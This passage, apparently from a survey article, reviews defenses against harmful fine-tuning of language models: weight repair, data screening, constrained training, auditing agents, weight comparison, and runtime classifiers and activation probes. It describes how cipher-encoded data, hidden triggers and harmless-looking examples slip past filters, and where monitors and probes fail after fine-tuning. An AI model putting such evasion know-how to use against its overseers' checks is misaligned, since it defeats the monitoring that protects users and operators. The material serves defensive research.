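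The experiment covers one model and one training method, and it retrains the model, whereas the methods above mostly edit it. Seth and colleagues consider it an open question whether repairs made with SafeTune's methods survive repeated fine-tuning. Still, the result is a reason for an owner to keep the original model and start again from it when possible, because a model repaired several times may carry traces of every round.

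Zhang's team also compared ways to retrain. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the safer of two answers, usually restored safety best but noticeably reduced Llama's general ability. Retraining on a dataset that covered more categories of harm also gave better repairs.

### A willing owner, a trusted copy and a test that finds the damage

Repair depends on the model's owner wanting it, and the publishers of the stripped models that 10a Labs counted have no reason to restore what they removed on purpose. If someone else repairs one of these models and publishes the result, the stripped version is still available.

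An owner who accepts a repair can also reverse it. In the two-weight example, going from (3, 0) back to (3, −1) takes one subtraction, and in practice an owner who kept the earlier file can just restore it. TRACE therefore assumes that the provider keeps both the weights and the patch on its own servers. With Q-realign, the repair exists only in the quantized copy, so an owner who later shares the full-precision file shares the damaged model. A hosting company is in a better position than the original developer because it can repair an untrusted model before serving it, as Zhang and colleagues have in mind, and its customers never hold the weights.

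Most of these methods also need a trusted reference model. RESTA, LSSF and Safe LoRA compare an aligned model with an unaligned one, and EnchTable needs both the pretrained model and an aligned model of the same architecture. A hospital that did its own fine-tuning has the original model, but someone who downloads a derivative of a derivative may not know what it came from. If the reference model has a flaw, the repair may pass it on.

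Merging makes repair harder. People often average the weights of two fine-tuned models to try to get the abilities of both. Suppose an owner averages the repaired model, at (3, 0), with another that fine-tuning has moved by (1, −3). The result is (2, −1.5), which is less safe than the first model was before its repair. A repair corrects only the current weights and doesn't protect against later additions, so it has to come after the last merge.

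General-purpose merging methods are unreliable for this repair either. Wu and colleagues used the TIES method to combine a safety vector with three models based on Llama 3, and the unsafe share rose in all three, from 8.3% to 54.7% in the biomedical model. If the merged models descend from different original models, there may be no single reference for measuring the damage.

The owner must also be able to detect the damage. Someone could train a model to behave well except when a request contains a particular trigger. In the example, a third weight that matters only when the trigger is present would represent this behavior. If fine-tuning moved the weights by (3, −1, −2), a safety vector of (0, 2, 0) would restore the second weight but leave the third shifted by −2. Tests without the trigger would then show a full recovery.

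Pruning might similarly fail, because the weights behind the hidden behavior may contribute little on the harmful examples that Antidote uses to choose which weights to remove. Projection or random noise could remove the behavior by luck, but the owner would have no way of knowing. The results above all come from requests without a planted trigger, so they don't show whether any of these methods removes the hidden behavior.

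A general safety test can miss damage that nobody tried to hide. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which many owners would accept. On requests about unfair lending, however, the share of answers that used protected attributes such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After a repair to the weights, the general refusal rate was 93.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, so an owner who ran only that test would have concluded that the repair had worked. But 91.7% of the lending answers still contained such justifications.

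Developers also need a good test for damage before they start a repair, because repairing an undamaged model can harm it. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 resisted most attempts to remove its safeguards. When the team gave the resulting, largely undamaged models more safety training, several of the training methods made them less safe.

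## Controls at a fine-tuning service: data, training run and finished model

A fine-tuning provider can act before a model is damaged, because it receives the training data, runs the training and decides whether the customer may use the result. If an insurance company uploads 1,000 sample conversations to train an assistant, the provider can screen the file, limit what the model learns from it, and test the finished model before giving the company access. The provider doesn't know whether the company is honest, or whether some examples are harmful by accident, so it needs controls that stop misuse without turning away ordinary customers.

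### Screening the uploaded examples

Fine-tuning services usually screen training data by running a moderation model over each example. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes such a screen for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training starts, the service checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. This should catch careless uploads and crude attacks.

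Checking examples one at a time can miss harm that builds up across a dataset, because training adds up the effects of all the examples. In the two-weight example, suppose each of the company's 1,000 conversations moves the safety weight by −0.002. A filter that rejected any example with an effect worse than −0.1 would accept every one, but together they would move the weight by −2, enough to cancel the whole safety vector. Real filters don't even measure an example's effect on the weights; they only check whether its text is harmful. The harm can also come from a pattern across many examples that are each harmless alone, in which case a stricter threshold doesn't help.

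Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation model on eight datasets that each produced a harmful model, and it flagged nothing in most of them. In a dataset with 1% harmful examples, it flagged only examples from the other 99%, including a passage about the fear of death. That 99% came from HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset. The moderation model flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, so a provider that tightened its threshold would have turned away honest users of HelpSteer without catching the harmful examples.

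A provider can instead score examples by their effect on the particular model. *DataShield* (2026) does this for harmless-looking instruction data by measuring how far each answer shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with compliance. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples kept their safeguards, while attacks succeeded much more often on versions trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. This could help the insurance company avoid safety drift that no content filter would predict. But the method scores each example separately, so it could miss something the model would learn only from the whole set.

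### Probes for disguised training data

Dishonest customers can also encode harmful training examples so that a filter finds only gibberish or innocent text. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested whether probes on the model's activations could catch this. The probes examine the finished model's activations during a request, rather than the uploaded file, so they detect the use of disguised training, not the training itself.

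The team fine-tuned separate versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on several harmless datasets and several encoded harmful ones. They then trained a single linear probe on activations from many of these versions and tested it on new requests. The probe's training data included four of the seven codes. The table shows the range of detection rates across codes.

| Monitor | Four familiar codes | Three unfamiliar codes |
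|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model judging the request itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| Separate frontier model | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% |
| Moderation model | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

The probe also classified at least 99.6% of prompts correctly on each of the harmless fine-tuned models. Youstra and colleagues report detection of over 99%, which is correct as an average, but the rate for one unfamiliar code was 96.8%. The fine-tuned model's own judgment was better on that code, at 99.7%, but a provider can't rely on it because the customer could have trained the model to approve harmful requests.

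A probe trained only on plain text did much worse on unfamiliar codes, and adding a single family of codes to its training data produced most of the improvement. This suggests that the model represents harmful meaning similarly across codes. The team did not test the probe against customers who know about it and try to train the model to evade it, which is the main gap in the evidence. They also did not test a known class of attack in which even the model's answers look harmless.

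### Limiting what the training run can learn

If 100 of the insurance company's 1,000 examples are harmful and pass the screen, the provider can still reduce their effect during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, do this by penalizing certain changes to the weights. AsFT uses the same projection P as Safe LoRA, the repair method, to pick out the alignment directions, those in which safety training moved the weights. It trains the model to minimize

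L_task + λ‖(I − P)ΔW‖

L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples, and (I − P)ΔW is the part of the weight change that lies outside the alignment directions. The model can still change outside those directions, but only when the improvement on the task outweighs the penalty. AsFT applies this constraint during training, so the model can adapt to it as it learns, whereas Safe LoRA removes the outside part in one step after training.

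In the main test, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest about sorting news articles by topic. After ordinary fine-tuning, 17.6% of the model's answers to new harmful requests were unsafe. AsFT reduced this to 4.0%, with the same 84.3% accuracy on the news task as ordinary fine-tuning. Safe LoRA reduced unsafe answers to 5.6%, but accuracy fell to 81.2%.

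AsFT doesn't require identifying the harmful examples, so in principle it could also limit the effect of disguised ones, though the tests used only openly harmful examples. A weakness in its reasoning is that the penalty is zero for moving the weights straight back along the alignment directions, which would undo the safety training. Yang and colleagues argue that harmful training pushes the weights in other directions, and they found its updates almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But random directions were also almost at right angles to it, at about 0.0085, as expected with so many weights, so this measurement is much weaker evidence for AsFT than the low harmful scores.

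Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reduce the influence of individual examples. For a request x, their method compares the probability of the customer's answer y with that of a stock refusal y_r:

r = log [p(y | x) / p(y_r | x)]

If the model would much rather refuse, r is low. Each example i in a training batch then gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a batch has one ordinary example with r = 2 and one harmful example with r = −2. In ordinary training each would count for half. With τ = 1, the ordinary example gets a weight of 0.98 and the harmful one 0.02.

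This works only while the model still tends to refuse, and harmful training weakens that tendency. Antibody therefore also requires the provider to harden the model before customers fine-tune it. The provider trains the model with a method close to Booster and teaches it to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful training.

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics problems and 20% harmful. A moderation model flagged 23.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests when there was no defense and 1.2% when Antibody was used. Hardening alone lowered the figure to 13.0%, adding the weights lowered it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 10.9% to 15.1%.

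Antibody performed much worse when the ordinary examples were general instructions from AlpacaEval. The moderation model flagged 24.2% of its answers, compared with 39.5% for the undefended model and 11.4% for Lisa, an older method that alternates between customer data and safety examples and limits how far the weights move. Like screening, Antibody is also weak against examples that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination. It gives an example a low weight only if the model recognizes a reason to refuse it, so these examples will probably count in full.

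### An agent that audits the finished model

Once training ends, the provider can test the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, an undated guide for customers, the company assesses each model in 13 safety categories, including self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed.

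A fixed test can miss a model that misbehaves only under conditions the customer knows about. Egler and colleagues made their eight harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past its existing defenses. Many also looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests until the team adapted the requests to what each model had learned.

The team therefore built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job as a human auditor might. It has access to the training dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no special training. It had six tools, which it could use in any order and as often as it liked:

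- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset, which other models prepare in chunks so that no example goes unread
- send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers
- write and run Python code
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- run that test again in a form adapted to what it suspects

At the end, the agent gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks any job whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

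Of the eight harmful jobs, two produced models that complied when they received a particular standing instruction, and two taught the model to communicate in code. One used ordinary data with harmful examples hidden in it, making up 1% of the total. Another used insecure program code, which can make a model behave badly well beyond programming. A variant of that job produced the bad behavior only after a trigger. The last used lists of numbers from a badly behaved model, which can pass on that model's behavior even though the numbers look meaningless. The five harmless jobs, some of them hard cases, used two sets of general instructions, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

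The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits of harmful jobs that reached the threshold when the provider tolerates a given false-alarm rate.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
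| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Dataset and queries, ten audits and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that threshold it caught every kind of attack at least some of the time, and the lists of numbers were the hardest to detect. The summary tool let it find harmful examples that made up 1% of the training data, which it would otherwise have found only by chance.

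The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Setting the threshold to rule it out cuts detection to 6.2%. The agent that had only the dataset, queries and the adapted test is a safer choice, because its detection rate barely depends on the threshold.

The last row of the table shows another way to make the result more stable. Ten agents audit the same job separately, and an eleventh reads their reports, investigates further and gives the final score. With only the dataset and queries, this raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Ten audits and a review would probably add about a tenth to the cost of a job.

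False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. At the headline rates, the agent would flag about 56 harmful jobs and 999 harmless ones, so about one flagged job in 19 would be harmful. The false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, since Egler and colleagues deliberately included some difficult harmless jobs. Even so, a provider would need human review or a second check of flagged jobs before accusing anyone.

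Some of the false alarms were partly correct. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and an honest customer would presumably want to know that. Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary instruction data can cause safety drift. Other alarms were less useful. The agent often gave the protein job a high score because it misclassified the data as false medical information, which is worrying for anyone who fine-tunes on specialized medical text. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model, so better tools can produce more false alarms.

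Detecting about half of all attacks isn't enough to stop a persistent customer. If every attack had the average detection rate and each audit were independent, someone who submitted three jobs would get at least one past the auditing agent 82% of the time. But the provider would have flagged some of those attempts and could close the account. Attackers might also write training examples to mislead the agent. The team's own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect someone more skilled could succeed.

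### Comparing the tuned model with the original

A training example shows what the customer wants the model to imitate, but not how the model will respond to a request that isn't in the file. That response depends on the combined effect of all the examples and on what the model already knew. Comparing the tuned model's responses with the original model's measures the effect of the training directly. If the original refuses a request and the tuned model answers it, the training is almost certainly responsible. If both answer it, the customer didn't cause the problem.

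In one of the audits by Egler's team, the agent worked out a code from three training examples and sent the same encoded harmful request to the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original couldn't understand it, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. The agent needed the dataset to know what to ask and both models to show that the training had created the behavior.

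A provider can also compare the weights, without running either model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first train sets of reference models from the same original, some only on harmful answers, some only on refusals and some only on ordinary tasks. Let μ_C be the average weight change from harmful training and μ_N the average for the other two kinds. They then find the nonnegative numbers γ_C and γ_N that best fit the customer's weight change Δ:

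Δ ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

If the best fit has γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, for example, s is 0.25. This is a measure of resemblance to harmful training and not an estimate of the share of harmful examples, but the two rise together very closely. (Bao and colleagues call their method TRACE, though it has nothing to do with the repair method of that name.)

They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, AUROC averaged 0.995 across four models with seven or eight billion weights. The average was 0.998 when the harmless models had been trained on the same harmful requests but with refusals as the answers. The method can therefore distinguish an attacker from a customer who uploads harmful requests to teach the model to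 refuse them. A filter that looks only for harmful topics could miss this difference.

The method was poor at finding hidden triggers. On models that misbehaved only after a trigger, its AUROC was 0.232, worse than guessing, and adding reference models trained on the same kind of trigger raised it only to 0.721. Egler's auditing agent could identify a trigger from the dataset, and it gave the trigger case some of its highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that the high scores came from documents about such triggers in the agent's training, so it might give lower scores to a less familiar attack. A provider that has both the data and the weights would do well to use both kinds of audit.

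*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the original and tuned models on the same 10 to 30 prompts and compares their activations, after filtering out differences that seem to reflect only writing style. On a model with half a billion weights, it detected contamination perfectly when just 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. A test based on the model's answers found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. But when Bao and colleagues adapted the method to their larger models, its average AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.73. Their adaptation may account for part of the drop, but a provider shouldn't assume that the method will work perfectly on its own models.

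An outside auditor may have neither the weights nor the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), designed for this case, only queries the two models and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. The auditor has to start with a list of tasks that includes the attacker's target, which is a strong assumption when nobody knows what that target was.

### Which checks providers say they run

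Microsoft gives the fuller public account. Its page, which Egler and colleagues date to July 2025, describes the screen before training and a test afterwards. The test simulates conversations with the finished model and looks for the same kinds of harmful content as the screen. If the model produces too much, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training. Customers can't change the thresholds. These checks matter more now because OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning platform, and Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

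OpenAI's guide describes only the test of the finished model, but the company has at times screened uploaded data too. Qi and colleagues encountered this screening in 2023. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that the service rejected their data as an "unsafe training file" without explaining why. They insist that their data broke no rules, but outsiders can't check this.

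The test of the finished model has also given unpredictable results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on the forum, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's test after training on a dataset that had passed before with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation after training. A malicious customer could leave it off, so it can't replace a mandatory safety check.

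Neither Microsoft's page nor OpenAI's guide gives the numerical thresholds, the share of harmful jobs the checks catch, or the share of honest customers they block. Neither mentions constraints on the training run, an agent that reads the dataset as a whole, or a comparison between the tuned model and the original. The companies may do some of this privately, and they have a reason to keep details from attackers. But they could publish error rates, which customers and regulators currently lack, without revealing how the checks work.

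## Filtering outputs and monitoring activations while the model runs

Tests of a finished model can't cover every request users will later send. If the tests missed safety drift, or a customer trained a hidden trigger into the model, the harmful behavior may first appear in a user's conversation. A monitor gives the operator a chance to block the answer, suspend the account or ask a person to review the conversation.

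### Classifiers, judges and probes

A classifier is a separate model that takes a prompt, an answer or both and estimates how likely the text is to break a policy. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) was an early example built on a language model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and trained them on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. On 5,000 real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

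A judge is a general language model that is given a conversation and written instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict or a score. To change the policy, the operator only has to rewrite the instructions. General models also handle unfamiliar inputs better, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). But the paper estimates that a judge about as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of every conversation.

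A probe uses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. If h is the model's activations at one token, a simple probe gives the score

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b come from training on labeled examples and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights takes about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Anthropic's earlier work on the idea, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

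A probe produces a score at every token, and the operator has to turn these scores into one decision. Averaging them works badly on long inputs. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score 4 each, and its other 19,950 tokens score −2 each. The average is −1.985, so the prompt looks harmless. Kramár's team found that existing probes did poorly on long prompts for this kind of reason, and designed one that uses the highest scores instead. But if the decision depends on the single highest score, one stray token can set off an alarm. Cunningham's team averages scores over 16 neighboring tokens during training. A window inside the harmful passage would still average 4, while a window with one stray 4 among harmless tokens would average about −1.6.

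Labels cause another difficulty. Each training conversation has one label, but a harmful conversation often begins harmlessly, and a probe that learned to treat the beginning as harmful would raise false alarms. Cunningham's team therefore weights the training loss at token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score before conversion to a probability and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that already look harmful dominate the loss, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty.

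### Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse

The most detailed comparison of a probe with judges comes from Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, the company's model of 501 billion weights. The probe is meant to detect help with hacking, which is difficult because defenders need much the same help.

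The training data came from traces, which are records of Beam and other models acting as agents. The traces include users' messages, the models' reasoning and their use of tools. A language model divided each trace into chunks, each a separate request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk as harmful or harmless. The team trained the probe on about a million chunks. The probe has only about 350,000 weights and keeps a small running memory so that earlier messages can affect the current score.

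The team set each monitor's alarm thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a validation set, then tested the monitors on 6,282 new traces and on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acting as a judge.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
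| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's 20-point lead is in locating harm within a trace. If the operator only needs to know whether a trace contains harm, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points. That lead grows to 15.3 points at a stricter setting that allows alarms on 1% of harmless validation traces, where the probe detected 80.2% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 detected 64.9%.

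Some of the probe's lead over the judges may come from the labels. The team labeled the training and test data with the same procedure, so the probe could learn how that procedure applies the policy, while the judges had only a prompt and one attempt per chunk. The judges did better on isolated requests when few false alarms were acceptable. They also flagged fewer coding sessions, though they scored each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at every token.

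When a model can run commands, a late alarm may come after the damage is done. Of the probe's first alarms on 2,828 harmful traces, 279 came before the first harmful chunk, 1,586 during it, and 795 after it. The probe raised no alarm on the other 168 traces.

An automated attacker had also made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from Beam, and 8.27% of them had succeeded. When the team replayed the successful attempts, the probe caught most of them, which reduced the success rate to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe and couldn't adapt to it, yet at least one attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested.

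The probe's advertised effect is a 0.6% loss of throughput, the amount of text the system produces per second, with 64 people using it at once. The team got this figure by running the probe on a fifth graphics card beside the four that ran Beam, which is 25% more hardware. When the probe shared one of the four cards, throughput fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing a card is probably the better choice for most operators, and it still takes much less computing than having a large judge model check every step.

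### Why most alarms are false, and what a second check does

As with audits of fine-tuning jobs, most alarms are false when harmful cases are rare. Suppose that users send a million requests and 1,000 are harmful. A monitor that catches 93.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises

0.931 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 999,000 = 931 + 49,950 = 50,881 alarms

Only 931 of the flagged requests, or 1.8%, are true positives. An operator that blocked every flagged request would also block one harmless request in 20. The example uses Reflection AI's rates for illustration, although its 93.1% detection rate is for chunks and its 5% false-positive rate is for whole traces.

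With a stricter threshold, the monitor detects 80.2% of harmful requests and has a 1% false-alarm rate. Still only 7.4% of its alarms are real, and it misses 198 harmful requests instead of 69.

Providers therefore use a cheap check on everything and a closer one on whatever it flags. If a judge then confirms 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 884 real and 500 false alarms remain, and 64% of the alarms are real. With c₁ as the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the judge and f the share of requests passed on, the average cost per request is

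c₁ + f · c₂

Here f is about 0.05, so if the first check takes almost no compute, the operator uses about a twentieth of the compute needed to judge everything.

The judge can't recover the 69 harmful requests that the first check missed, which is a reason to set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms. The two monitors also need to make different mistakes, because a judge that flagged the same harmless requests would confirm most of the false alarms. Cunningham's team found some support for combining the two kinds of monitor. On attack attempts, a probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other.

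Cunningham and colleagues built such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checks every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier checks the exchange too. The final score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a closer check, and the full system flagged and refused 0.05% of queries. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of all queries were refused by mistake.

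The team reached this design in stages. To test each stage, they paid people to find attacks that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live queries refused |
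|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer with the prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result, though newer models and faster software account for part of it. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in the last design in 198,000 attempts. At the third design's rate they would have found about 1.7, so the difference doesn't show that the last design is stronger. All three later designs seem better than the first, but the team also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the guarded model. In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the last design that worked on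 all eight questions. Experts outside the paid program found such attacks on the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original work. The better comparison is with the 0.073% the team measured for its own version of the old design. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, so the final design's very low compute use may have come with slightly more refusals.

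Google DeepMind's design gives the probe two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags prompts that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a judge. With the judge reading about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. In one comparison, combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since used this work to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

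Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's system, which also has two tiers. The first tier only checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. Users should find it hard to get past this check by making a request sound innocent, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology homework, to the second tier, which takes more compute.

### What fine-tuning does to a monitor that reads text

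Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a classifier or judge that runs as a separate model. Even if a customer trains away every refusal, the filter will work as before. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that text filters are easier to reuse across models for this reason.

Fine-tuning may change the text that a filter checks. Anthropic's second design improved on its first partly by checking each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. This helps less if a customer has fine-tuned the model to use a private code, because the key may then be in the weights and in neither the prompt nor the answer.

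For honest customers, false alarms are the more likely problem. In its tests, Cunningham's team set the thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. A hospital's assistant might get questions about poisons and infections all day, and a filter that refuses one query in 2,000 from the general public could refuse a much larger share of the hospital's. The team found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its classifiers did.

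In Reflection AI's results, the false-alarm rate varied with the source of the traces. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless traces from the company's synthetic data, 6.9% from deployment and 19.3% from one outside supplier, although the last figure rests on few traces. An operator therefore needs to measure false alarms on the customer's own traffic before relying on a published rate.

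### Whether probes survive fine-tuning

A probe is more vulnerable to fine-tuning than a text filter is, because fine-tuning changes the activations h while the probe's parameters w and b stay fixed. Several teams have tested this by training a probe on one model, freezing the probe, and applying it to a modified version of that model.

If fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by an angle θ, and does nothing else, a frozen probe keeps cos θ of the separation. A rotation of 30° leaves 87%, which is usually enough. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured rotations of 17° to 35° between four base models and their successors, including ordinary chat models and models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. On the main test set, AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores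 higher than a harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On another test set, the probes showed a different fault, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

Duan found much more damage. He trained probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals on two models, one with two billion weights and one with seven billion, and then modified the models in 12 ways. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, and in 54% after LoRA on a compressed model. In both groups, about one probe in seven became unusable, which he defined as an AUROC below 0.70. Compression without fine-tuning caused a drop that large in only 2% of cases and made no probe unusable.

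Two other papers report losses. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), performance fell by as much as 8.1 points after a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals. *SaLoRA* (2025) found that probe accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA.

Much of the disagreement may come from where each probe takes its activations. Cao and colleagues studied 138 fine-tuned models. In those whose refusals had weakened, a frozen probe at the last token of the request missed at most 3% of harmful requests, while one at the last token before the answer missed a median of 39%. Duan's probes used the last token of the formatted prompt, which is probably the less reliable position, whereas Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the prompt with no chat formatting. Neither paper tests whether position explains the disagreement.

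Just before the answer, the harmful requests that had moved furthest toward the harmless side were the ones the model went on to answer. A frozen probe at that position is therefore most likely to miss the requests that the model also fails to refuse, where a miss does the most harm.

Moving the probe to the end of the request only partly solves the problem. When Cao and colleagues tried harmful requests from sources the probe had never seen, it flagged only 27% to 51% of them at that position, even before any fine-tuning. Just before the answer, it flagged 97% to 99%, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to sound harmful. An operator has to choose between the end of the request, where the probe is stable under fine-tuning but misses many unfamiliar harmful requests, and the position just before the answer, where it catches nearly all of them but raises many false alarms and fine-tuning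 degrades it more.

A probe can also have a high AUROC in a paper and still fail in use, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. Suppose harmful requests score around 5, harmless ones around −5, and the alarm sounds above 0. If fine-tuning moves the harmful requests to −1, they still rank above the harmless ones, so AUROC remains perfect, but the alarm never sounds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that after harmful fine-tuning, frozen probes still ranked requests fairly well, but their old thresholds were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 cases.

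Duan offers a cheap repair. The operator runs the same unlabeled prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and finds a matrix A that maps the new activations h′ back to the old ones, so that Ah′ ≈ h. The old probe then works on the mapped activations:

p = σ(w · Ah′ + b)

This repaired all 111 damaged cases he tried it on. He counted recovering half of the lost AUROC as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the harmfulness probes returned to about their original level of 0.95. A fine-tuning provider could do this automatically after every job because it has both the original and the modified model, but someone with only the modified model could not.

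The repair may not work against someone who trains a model to evade the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which uses probe scores as a training signal for good behavior, warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the bad behavior continues. It addresses this by refitting the probe as the model changes. Customers of a fine-tuning service normally can't see the provider's probe scores, which makes it harder for them to evade the probe deliberately.

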